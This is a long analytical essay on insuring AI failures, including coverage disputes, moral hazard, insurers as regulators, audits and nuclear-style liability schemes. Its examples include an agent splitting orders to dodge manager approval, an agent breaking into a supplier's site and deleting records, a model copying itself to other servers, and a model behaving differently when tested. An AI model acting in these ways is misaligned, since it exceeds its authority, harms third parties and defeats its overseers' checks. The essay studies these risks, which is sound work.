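The best way to read a policy is to ask the insurer in writing what it would pay for specific failures. The table applies this approach to four failures at the distributor. The entries for the two AI products are based on the assumptions that the distributor could buy them and that the contracts match the sellers' announcements. The entries do not account for retentions.

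| Failure | Ordinary general liability | With CG 40 47 | Armilla | Cowbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's advice breaks a customer's machine | Probably covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Agent buys $5 million of trouble in unwanted heaters | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful, as it is the company's own loss | Partly, with room for dispute |
| Agent pays for cancelled orders and the supplier goes bankrupt | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful, for the same reason | Covered |
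| Agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up usage charges | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful, for the same reason | Covered |

The third failure is close to one of Cowbell's examples in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). An agent that pays bills misreads which ones a manager has approved, and the company can't recover all the money because a supplier has gone into liquidation.

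The distributor's $5 million loss on the heaters is harder to claim for. It includes $3 million of unsellable stock and $1.5 million of lost profit, but Cowbell's cover for transactions pays for "unrecovered funds". An insurer could argue that the distributor didn't lose its funds but spent them on heaters, which it received. The distributor could answer that stock nobody will buy is as good as lost. The contract's definition of a loss would decide this, so the distributor should settle the question before it pays the premium.

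If the policy doesn't cover the stock, the covered loss is $2 million and the insurer pays at most $1.75 million. With a 2% chance of the failure, the cover is worth $35,000 a year, less than a quarter of the $146,000 premium. If the policy doesn't cover lost profit either, the cover is worth $5,000 a year.

The payout for many small losses depends on whether the policy treats them as one event. The broken machine cost the distributor $20,000, well below a $250,000 retention. Suppose the chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 30 customers, for a total loss of $600,000. If the policy treats these as one event, the insurer pays $350,000. If it treats them as 30 events, each loss falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. For very large losses, the distributor would prefer separate events. If the policy had a limit of $5 million per event and no annual maximum, two failures of $5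 million each would bring the distributor $9.5 million as separate events, but only $5 million as one. Stewarts says that how a policy groups losses could make it either very valuable or worthless.

### When an agent goes beyond its authority

Suppose the distributor's agent, searching for a better price, exploits a flaw in a supplier's website without being asked to. It reads confidential price lists and deletes some of the supplier's records. OpenAI's agents did something similar to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

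The supplier is in the better position. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whoever or whatever gained it, so Stewarts thinks existing policies may well pay. They could cover the investigation, data restoration and lost income. The supplier's customers may also have a claim if their policies cover interruptions at another company.

The distributor will find it harder to claim because it operated the agent. Once the supplier's insurer has paid, it can usually sue the distributor in the supplier's place, and the distributor will then try to claim on a policy of its own.

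| Policy | What its holder must show | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cyber policy | Someone or something entered its systems without permission | Whether the policy has an AI exclusion |
| Distributor's cyber policy | A "system failure" as the policy defines it | The agent acted outside the distributor's systems, which kept working |
| Distributor's errors and omissions policy | A claim that it did something wrong | Whether it took reasonable steps to control the agent |
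| Distributor's general liability policy | A kind of legal claim that the policy covers | Whether existing law fits an agent's actions, and any AI exclusion |

An errors and omissions policy normally requires a wrongful act by the policyholder. Stewarts doubts that a claimant can establish one merely by showing that an agent "went rogue". The claimant would have to show that the distributor failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the break-in. A distributor that took reasonable care may owe the supplier nothing, but it could still face large legal bills, so it should check whether the policy pays for its defence when the claim turns out to be unfounded.

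Unauthorised access is harder to show in the heater order. The agent used a login that the distributor had given it, placed orders it was able to place, and harmed no outsider. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla, told Reuters that cases with no conventional attacker, and possibly no misuse of a login, are the hardest for cyber policies. The distributor could argue that splitting an order to avoid a manager's approval was itself unauthorised. That argument might succeed if the policy covers people who misuse access they legitimately hold, such as employees who steal data. But the insurer could reply that the agent made a bad purchase and that cyber insurance has never covered bad purchases.

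Insurers disagree about where to draw this line. QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Jenny Soubra of Verisk's underwriting business said that if an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not classify it as a cyber event. An insurer could hold either position and still refuse the heater claim. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* argues that AI mostly multiplies risks insurers already cover, so false advice from a model may still be an errors and omissions loss. That is true of many AI failures, but it helps policyholders only when an existing policy covers the underlying loss.

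Insurers may also argue that the harm was intentional, because many liability policies exclude injury that the policyholder "expected or intended". Hunton's *Rogue AI*, by a lawyer who represents policyholders, reports that insurers see a real question about whether this exclusion applies when an AI system causes harm by itself. It replies that the ordinary rules for interpreting policies favour the policyholder. Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind, so nobody should attribute an AI agent's apparently deliberate act to the company that ran it.

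The policyholders' lawyers have the better argument where managers knew nothing. A company that uses an agent doesn't thereby intend every harm it causes, just as a company that runs delivery vans doesn't intend their crashes. Insurers have a stronger case if managers knew of earlier break-ins and left the agent running. The outcome would probably depend on the distributor's records, and Hunton advises companies to treat their safety procedures and test results as future evidence in court.

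Cowbell's policy avoids some of these arguments because cover is triggered when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, even without an attacker or break-in. Any dispute is then about what the agent was authorised to do, which is unclear when a rule limits individual orders but not their total. Before buying such a policy, the distributor should write down what the agent may buy, how much it may spend in a day and which systems it may access, and ask the insurer to attach that list to the contract.

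## Whether insurers make AI companies more careful

An insurer that asks the distributor to write down what its agent may do changes how the distributor runs the agent. But insurance also leaves the distributor with less to lose if the agent fails, so it can make the distributor more or less careful overall.

Suppose the distributor buys the policy under which it pays the first $1 million of losses from a severe failure. A daily check on how much the agent has ordered from each supplier would cost $30,000 a year and cut the chance of such a failure from 2% to 1%. The table shows how much the managers would expect the check to save the distributor each year.

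| Situation | Expected saving | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50,000 | Yes |
| Insurance, with no discount for the check | $10,000 | No |
| Insurance, with a $40,000 discount | $50,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, and managers think the failure is four times rarer than it is | $12,500 | No |
| The same managers, with insurance and the discount | $42,500 | Yes |

Without a discount, the insurer gets $40,000 of the benefit, so the distributor has no reason to install the check, a problem known as moral hazard. The discount only restores the incentive the distributor would have had without insurance. In this example, insurance makes the distributor more careful than it would be uninsured only if its managers underestimate the risk and the insurer doesn't. But managers that optimistic probably wouldn't pay $123,000 for the policy unless a bank or a customer required it.

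### Insurers as regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas. Insurers see claims from many clients and, unlike government agencies, lose money if they misjudge a risk. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article, adds that an insurer can put a price on each precaution instead of requiring it. Clients that can take the precaution cheaply will do so, and the rest will pay the higher premium.

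Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly help other people. LoJack, a transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car, deters car theft in general, so each one protects other owners too. A driver has little reason to pay for that benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars does have a reason to. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often gave a 20% discount to drivers who installed LoJack.

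Insurers can also accept most applications without checking them, investigate only the clients who later make a claim, and refuse to pay those who lied. If the distributor said it checked its agent's daily orders but didn't, it could lose its cover when it made a claim. This approach costs much less than inspecting every client, but it does nothing about honest mistakes, since a distributor with a broken check may give the same answer as one whose check works.

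The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think such hopes are too high. Trout summarises the critics' examples: insurers have failed to cooperate with one another, underpriced risks to win customers, and helped clients avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information. Critics also say that most of insurers' safety work only undoes harm that insurance itself causes, like the discount that restores the distributor's check.

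*The Dark Side of Insurance* makes the more cynical argument that although each insurer gains in the short term when its own clients have fewer losses, insurers as a group need risk to stay in business. This is probably a minor concern for AI at present. Insurers are refusing to cover AI risks because they seem too large and uncertain, so insurers would sell more cover if the risks fell.

### Factories, cars and homes

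Supporters of regulation by insurers rely heavily on history. The table gives three of their main cases.

| Risk | What insurers did | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work | Sent inspectors and safety engineers to employers | US injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 |
| Cars | Paid for crash tests and lobbied for airbags | US deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century |
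| Homes | Gave discounts for sprinklers and storm shutters, and paid for a laboratory that simulates hurricanes | How well test buildings withstood damage, with no figure for homes in general |

Trout cites the figures for factories and cars as successes to which insurers contributed, but the figures don't separate insurers' contribution from other causes. Insurers began funding crash ratings after the Second World War, so the ratings can't explain any earlier fall in deaths, and roads and medicine also improved. In factories, new laws in the 1910s made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, which gave them a reason to improve safety even without inspections.

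There is better evidence for the narrower claim that workplaces become safer when insurers base an employer's premium on its own injury record. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that this happened, especially at larger firms. A small firm's record contains little information, because if one worker in 100 is injured each year, a firm with 20 workers will have no injuries in about four years out of five.

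The distributor has the same problem with severe failures, which happen once in 50 years on average. Its record of routine errors is informative, but the distributor pays for those errors itself. An insurer that wants to reward the distributor for preventing severe failures therefore has to judge its precautions directly.

In all of these cases, someone had to pay for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft state report, argues that insurance probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable. A vendor whose contracts cap its liability at $400,000 per customer needs little cover for customers' losses, so its insurer has little reason to inspect it for risks that could cause those losses.

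### What cyber insurance achieved

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. The department hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward clients for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers instead helped companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability, but did little to improve the companies' security.

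Cyber insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most kinds of attack. Attackers also kept changing their methods. An unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many clients' premiums. The data on AI may be just as poor. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) includes agents that place unwanted orders among the risks that insurers will struggle to model. Crashes of self-driving cars are easier to model because they are frequent enough to count and hard to hide.

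Cyber insurers also had trouble judging their clients' defences. Most relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, while leaving it off for some old accounts. An insurer that insisted on a proper technical assessment risked losing the client to a competitor that didn't, so most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. Under that kind of pricing, the distributor would get no discount for its daily check, so insurance would give it no reason to install it.

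Insurers did not learn all they could from their own claims. They often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation of an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the client is sued. Trout agrees, and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, so the client may leave the same weakness in place.

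But Trout thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed to require a few defences, including multi-factor authentication. He also argues that even crude prices do some good. If the premium rises with the number of orders the agent places, the distributor will think harder before giving it more work. That would limit how much the distributor uses the agent, but it would not reward careful use.

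Studies disagree about the effects of cyber insurance. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a Geneva Association report (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies said they had spent more on security in order to apply for cyber insurance. This suggests that applying for cover prompts some spending, but it doesn't show that the spending prevented attacks. The report also cites a survey in which nearly a third of respondents didn't know of any free risk management services in their policies.

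Oyima-Antseleve (2023), in *Ahead of the Breach*, reaches the opposite conclusion, using security scores from October 2022 to October 2023 for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares. Companies with cyber insurance tended to have weaker security and suffer more attacks, which Oyima-Antseleve takes as a sign that they were buying insurance instead of improving their defences. But companies at higher risk have more reason to buy insurance, so this pattern could appear even if insurance didn't change anyone's behaviour.

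The industry's own figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), the insurer Coalition had 3% more claims per policyholder in 2025, but the average claim fell by 19% to $116,000. The cost per policyholder therefore fell by about 17%. We can't tell whether insurance caused this without knowing how losses changed at similar companies that didn't have it.

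Claims data can suggest which precautions insurers should require. Recamara, in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, describes a Marsh McLennan study of 12 common defences. Companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious one, though such companies may also be more careful in other ways. Most policies still do more to help clients deal with attacks than to prevent them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025). Cyber insurers have probably led more companies to adopt a few basic defences, but it is unclear whether their clients are safer than they would be without insurance.

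### Trout's model

Trout (2025) tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. He starts with an ideal company that knows all the risks and pays for all the harm it does. This company takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, so insurance can't improve its level of care and may make it worse. Real companies have reasons to take too little care, and insurers can correct some of these. Insurance reduces harm if the insurer's efforts increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

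Trout's employer, the AI insurance start-up AIUC, benefits if people believe that insurers make AI safer. He and two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, made that case for a general audience in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. His model is still useful because it also predicts where insurers will achieve little.

Trout finds several reasons for AI developers to take too little care. They are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars, and the race rewards spending on new capabilities over spending on safety. Companies short of money may be the worst affected. He cites studies in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. An insurer, by contrast, doesn't mind which developer wins as long as its claims stay low.

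Developers may also be overconfident, particularly young companies that have never had a disaster. Competition makes this worse through what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose the chance that a new kind of model causes a disaster is 2%, and five developers estimate it at 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. Their average is correct, but the developer that thinks the chance is 1% is the most likely to release first.

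A third problem is that a developer's safety research also helps its rivals. Suppose a $10 million project would reduce expected losses by $4 million at each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five could save up to $20 million. Car insurers funded crash tests for much the same reason. Developers also share a reputation, so one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned it against nuclear power.

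Accurate premiums alone would not end the race, because each developer would face the same costs and benefits as before. Trout thinks insurers have to do some of the safety work themselves, by studying risks, funding research and enforcing standards. Even then, he expects them to set a minimum level of safety, not the ideal one.

### Small product failures and catastrophes

Trout expects insurers to make little difference to small failures that harm a product's own customers, because market pressure already encourages companies to be careful about them. If an agent often orders the wrong parts, its vendor will lose business, insured or not.

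If insurers agree to carry the risk, Trout expects them to do the most good where a catastrophe would harm people who aren't the developer's customers, because those victims can't punish the developer by buying elsewhere. Such an event is also rare enough for managers to ignore and large enough to bankrupt the company. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

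The distributor's heater order falls between these cases. It is a product failure, but it happens about once in 50 years, so few customers would learn of it before choosing a vendor. Trout notes that companies tend to be less careful when buyers can't see how safe a product is. He thinks insurers can help by certifying products, because an insurer that might have to pay for failures has a reason to be honest about them. So an insurer's certificate could be more useful to the distributor than Trout's general view of product failures suggests.

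Trout thinks insurers are most likely to succeed when the law makes clear who is liable, without requiring proof of fault, and when one specialised insurer covers the few large developers. Such an insurer could afford to study the risk closely and wouldn't lose clients to a less demanding competitor. He doubts that the market will produce this by itself, and favours a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes.

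Today, by contrast, several start-ups compete for clients, and they mostly cover ordinary failures of AI products, where Trout's model predicts the least benefit. If their clients don't become much safer, that would be weak evidence about what a single insurer of catastrophic risks could achieve.

### How an insurer inspects an AI system

AIUC audits vendors against its safety standard, AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. Armilla also tests systems before it arranges insurance.

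Testing is clearly better than a questionnaire, because the insurer doesn't have to trust the vendor's answers. But the tester may be less strict if someone else pays the claims. Lloyd's insurers pay the claims on Armilla's policies, so they need to make sure that Armilla doesn't accept risky clients to win business.

Even a careful test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 times to trick the distributor's agent into an unauthorised payment and never succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 1,000 attempts would fail. Criminals making 100 similar attempts a day would then succeed about once every three days. The insurer would learn more by also testing whether the payment system blocks the payment after the agent has been tricked.

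The agent may also change after the policy begins. If the developer updates the underlying model every six weeks, a test on the first day of a one-year policy covers at most the first six weeks. Testing every three months would still miss some versions. The insurer could instead require a new test before each update goes live, or a fixed model version if the developer will keep one available. It should also ask about changes the distributor makes, such as raising the agent's spending limit from $10,000 to $100,000, which could matter more than a new model.

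Insurers face a harder problem if a system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model that can tell a test from real work could do something similar without being programmed to. More tests of the same kind would then make the insurer more confident but no better informed. The insurer could learn more from records of live orders, or from test orders that look exactly like real ones. A spending cap in the payment system limits what the model can spend whether or not it behaves differently in tests.

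An insurer that can't judge a system may refuse to cover it. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, hopes that such refusals will push AI companies to agree on safety standards. She says nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication common in the same way. CSIS is less hopeful and describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because they are excluding AI instead of setting standards for it.

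An exclusion removes moral hazard, since the company again pays for its own losses. But an insurer that applies the exclusion to every client doesn't reward any of them for better testing. The cyber insurers in Riedenstein's example had more influence because a company could get cover by improving its security.

### Outside auditors

Both sides of this debate want AI companies to disclose more. Schwarcz and Wolff praise California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and Trout calls it a step in the right direction. State legislators have also turned to outside auditors, who could check such reports, as in Illinois SB 315. The 2025 versions of two California bills proposed having state-approved private bodies certify AI models (SB 813) and creating a state register of AI auditors (AB 1405).

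Audits required by law could solve a problem that held back cyber insurers. A $40,000 technical audit of the distributor would use up nearly all of the $43,000 of its premium left after expected claims, so an insurer that paid for one would struggle to compete. If the law requires an audit, clients can't avoid it by choosing a less demanding insurer. Auditing a developer once is also much cheaper than having every insurer examine the same model, since a $1 million audit of a developer with 1,000 business customers costs $1,000 per customer.

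To set a price using an audit, an insurer would need to know the detailed findings, which version of the model the auditor tested, and what the auditor couldn't examine. A pass or fail result alone would be of little help. The distributor's insurer would also need to inspect the distributor, because an audit of the developer can't show how much the agent may spend or whether anyone checks its orders.

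Legal protection for certified developers, which SB 813 proposed in its 2025 version, could weaken an insurer's interest in good audits. If a certificate makes lawsuits harder to win, the developer's liability insurer will pay fewer claims even if the model causes just as much harm. The insurer would then want its clients to have certificates, but would have less reason to care how strict the auditors were. An insurer that covers the distributor's own losses, such as those from unwanted heaters, would still care, because the developer's legal protection doesn't reduce those losses.

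## Losses too large for private insurance

Audits and accurate premiums can show a developer how dangerous its model is, but a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model that could cause $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard would limit the damage to $50 billion. Either way, the claims would take everything the developer owns, so it gains nothing from the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The table compares three safeguards, assuming each disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year.

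| Safeguard | Total expected saving per year | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the damage, from $100 billion to $50 billion | $500 million | Nothing |
| Halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster | $500 million | $50 million |
| Halves the damage of a smaller disaster, from $10 billion to $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |

The developer has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the $100 billion disaster, and no incentive to contain it. Shavell added that such a company will buy too little liability insurance, because much of the premium would pay for claims it could otherwise avoid through bankruptcy.

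Trout checked whether AI developers are in this position by asking which of them a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. In 2025, he thought Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon could pay it but many start-ups could not. Anthropic could now pay it several times over from its cash and short-term investments.

Trout concludes that the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than the judgment-proof problem does. He relies partly on intuition. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. But a disaster could cost far more. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale, its developer would be judgment-proof, however rich it was.

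### The American nuclear scheme

In the 1950s, private insurers refused to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which sets out who compensates the public after a nuclear plant accident. Congress has renewed the act several times, most recently through 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). The table shows the current amounts, based on figures from the Congressional Research Service (2025).

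| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Next $15.8 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | Up to $165.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress approves payment | Not set |

The first layer works like ordinary insurance, with an annual premium. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the coverage, sets a single $500 million limit for the lifetime of each site, so one accident could use up the money available for a later one.

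The second layer makes every reactor owner pay for an accident at any plant, which gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service notes that this limit protects the owners but could delay payments to victims.

The act also caps the owners' liability at the total of these two layers. The cap helped to attract private investment, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors. But it shifts the risk of a very large accident to victims and taxpayers. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage, the two layers would cover about a third.

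If losses exceeded the first two layers, Congress would have to approve any federal payment, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from. People who want to copy this scheme for AI often overstate that commitment by describing the government as a third layer. CSIS, for example, says that the federal government "stands behind" the other two. The commitment was firmer in 1957, when the government promised $500 million on top of $60 million from private insurers. It later withdrew that promise as the number of reactors grew and their owners could share the cost.

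No US accident has yet exceeded the first layer. According to the NRC, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The act doesn't cover the cost of cleaning up an owner's own site, and the NRC worried that owners might be unable to pay for it. The NRC now requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site for that purpose.

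The second layer has therefore never had to pay, so the American record provides little evidence of how the scheme would handle a major disaster. The Japanese utility Tepco has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident, several times the American cap. Japanese law didn't limit Tepco's liability, but the government had to finance the company so that it could keep paying.

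### Applying the scheme to AI

In 2024, Trout proposed similar rules for the developers of the most advanced models. They would apply to a narrow set of catastrophes that harm people other than a product's users, and to events that could easily have become catastrophes. Developers would have to insure against these events, and their liability would be:

- **Strict**, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
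- **Limited**, so the developer could not owe more than a set amount.
- **Exclusive**, so victims could sue only the developer, and not the companies that used its model.

Exclusive liability would protect the distributor from victims' lawsuits if its agent played a part in a disaster. Trout and colleagues point out that such rules usually determine only whom the victims may sue. The developer could still demand that the distributor reimburse it under a clause like OpenAI's. To protect deployers fully, the law would have to override those clauses as well.

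The proposal would not help with the distributor's own $5 million loss if a shared model failed and many companies bought unwanted stock. That loss would come from the failure of a product the distributor chose to buy. The nuclear scheme is designed for cases where a developer can't pay the public for a disaster. An insurer that can't pay thousands of business customers at once is a separate problem.

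AI differs from nuclear power in ways that matter to an insurer. Only 95 reactors are covered, each in a known place and with a design the regulator has approved. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers inspect and rate the plants, and the ratings affect the premiums. There are even fewer AI developers, but thousands of companies run the same model with different tools and permissions, and a new version may replace it within weeks. If the developer has released the model for download, nobody can recall every copy.

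The small number of developers also makes the second layer harder to copy. To raise $15.8 billion, five developers would have to pay about $3.2 billion each, compared with $165.9 million per reactor. They might have to pay as the disaster was driving away their customers and investors. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a wider market crash, which would reduce the value of insurers' investments.

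A model can cause harm in many countries on the same day, whereas most of the damage from a reactor accident falls around one site. Congress can limit what victims recover in American courts, but a court in Brazil or Germany wouldn't have to apply that limit. A developer would therefore need either an international agreement or enough insurance to cover foreign claims above the American cap.

### Terrorism, rockets and ships

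Terrorism insurance shows why it is useful to agree in advance who decides whether an event counts as terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Banks required this cover for their loans, so major building projects stopped. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and property damage account for only $56 billion. They attribute most of the rest to fear and think insurers made it worse by withdrawing cover.

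In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government pays part of insurers' losses if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism. Certification is not automatic; the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, for example.

An AI scheme would need a similar rule. CSIS wants the law to state in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total losses must be and who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the two sides didn't settle until 2024. An AI failure could be harder to classify. If many distributors' AI agents bought too many heaters in the same month, the developer could blame the distributors' instructions and the distributors could blame the model.

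The amount of insurance required for a US rocket launch depends on the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each launch, and the operator must insure against outsiders' claims up to that amount or $500 million, whichever is lower. If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay a further amount, provided Congress supplies the money. A regulator could likewise require little insurance for an AI model that forecasts demand for heaters and a lot for one that can break into computer networks. But nobody can calculate the damage a model might do as reliably as engineers can calculate where a rocket's debris might land.

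Shipowners' mutual clubs show how other businesses can enforce an insurance requirement. A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, who share one another's losses. Shipowners have run such clubs since the 1850s, and a group of 12 clubs now insures about 90% of the world's ocean-going shipping by tonnage. If claims exceed the money a club has collected, it can ask its members for more.

Nearly all major oil ports refuse ships that lack this insurance. According to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used that rule against Iran in 2012 by cutting off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports plummeted. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to run models from uninsured developers, without waiting for an inspector to find them. But insurers could then stop the industry by withdrawing cover. CSIS notes that when insurers removed war-risk cover for the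 Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, shipowners found it too risky to use the strait even if they could find willing crews.

### Requiring developers to buy insurance

The insurance law that Trout proposed in 2025 applies some of these lessons. It would require each of the few developers with the most advanced models to carry about $2 billion or more of cover against certain catastrophes. The policies could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and could not be owned by the developer (a "captive").

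Trout contrasts this with a law requiring many developers and deployers to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects several insurers would compete to sell such policies, since most claims would be small. The insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would use their own captive insurers. The law would therefore add little protection against a disaster, despite the amount of insurance sold.

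The $2 billion requirement has the opposite problem, because ordinary insurers would not sell that much. Trout spoke to people in the industry and reports three rough limits:

| Cover for one developer | What he expects from private insurers |
|---|---|
| A few hundred million dollars | A few large insurers might sell it for 6% to 10% of the limit each year |
| Much more than $500 million | Too few insurers would be willing to sell it |
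| About $20 billion | The most that private insurers could carry for any company |

At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. An insurer that spent 65% of its premiums on claims, as in the distributor's policy, would charge that much if it expected a total loss once every 15 to 26 years. If the real risk is lower, the rest of the price pays for capital and the insurer's uncertainty. Cover of $2 billion would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at the same rates, which the largest developers could afford.

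Trout bases the $20 billion figure on the largest insurance programmes he could find, for companies such as airlines and nuclear operators. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of capital, but it also backs other cover that Trout roughly estimates at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. A single $100 billion claim would use up about a tenth of the capital insurers need to pay for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

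The gap between $500 million and $2 billion is deliberate, because Trout wants the law to force developers to create a new insurer, preferably a mutual. If they fail to agree, the government would make insurers form a joint underwriting association, which sells cover that no insurer will sell alone. Trout expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would, so the threat should encourage them to set one up. If neither were formed, the developers could not legally operate. Trout doesn't want that outcome, although people who think the technology is too dangerous might welcome it.

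In the $100 billion disaster, $2 billion of insurance would cover only 2% of the damage. The case for this law therefore depends less on compensation than on whether an insurer with $2 billion at stake would make developers more careful. The evidence from other industries on this is mixed.

It also matters who pays first. If the insurer covers the first $2 billion of a $5 billion disaster, the developer pays $3 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after the developer's own assets run out. A developer worth $10 billion would then pay the whole $5 billion, so it would have a stronger reason to prevent the disaster. But insurance would no longer save the company from bankruptcy, and Trout thinks that companies fighting to survive may cut spending on safety.

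Legislators have mostly avoided requiring insurance. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry it. The proposal capped operators' liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage from a single system, so it was aimed at ordinary accidents. The European Commission's later proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, did not include compulsory insurance. CSIS describes two American state laws that take other approaches. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Connecticut will license independent bodies to verify AI systems whose owners volunteer them.

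### Where more money could come from

Whether or not the law requires insurance, someone has to pay for losses that ordinary insurers can't cover. Leung and colleagues compare several ways to arrange this. The table describes four of them and includes Trout's explanation of why developers have not formed a mutual.

| Arrangement | Barrier it removes | What sets off payment | Why it doesn't exist yet |
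|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual | Members can't buy enough cover at a price they accept | A member's claim for an agreed type of AI incident | Competing developers have not managed to cooperate |
| Reinsurance pool | One insurer can't carry the losses from a shared model | Total claims from a named provider's failure | It is hard to define who belongs in the pool |
| Catastrophe bond | Insurers have too little capital | A measurable event, such as a long outage | No agreed measure matches the losses closely |
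| Government backstop | Private investors can't cover the largest losses | An official certifies the event and losses pass a threshold | No AI disaster has forced governments to act |

Trout and colleagues favour a mutual insurer for the companies that develop advanced models. These companies know more about the risk than any outside insurer, and their engineers could work for the mutual temporarily, as happens in the nuclear industry.

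A mutual with five members is too small for its claims to average out from year to year. If each member has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss, expected claims are $100 million a year. The mutual would have no claims in about 95% of years, but a single loss would equal 20 years of expected claims. To cover it, the mutual would have to buy reinsurance in advance or ask its members for more money afterward. If it relied on its members and the company that caused the loss went bankrupt, the other four would owe $500 million each. They could probably pay that, but a $20 billion loss would cost them $5 billion each. Trout and colleagues doubt that ordinary insurers would supply most of the money, so the mutual would depend on its members staying solvent.

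A reinsurance pool, in which insurers share their largest losses, would help cover the failure of an AI model with many business customers only if some insurers have clients who use other models. Leung and colleagues credit such a pool with restoring independence, but it would do so only under that condition. Pool Re in Britain has pooled terrorism losses since 1993, when reinsurers withdrew after an IRA bombing campaign. A bomb in London doesn't damage offices in Leeds, so insurers elsewhere can help to pay. Now suppose ten insurers each cover 1,000 distributors, all using the same AI model. If it fails and every distributor loses $5 million, each insurer owes $5 billion and the pool owes $50 billion. Pooling achieves nothing in this case because every insurer has the same loss.

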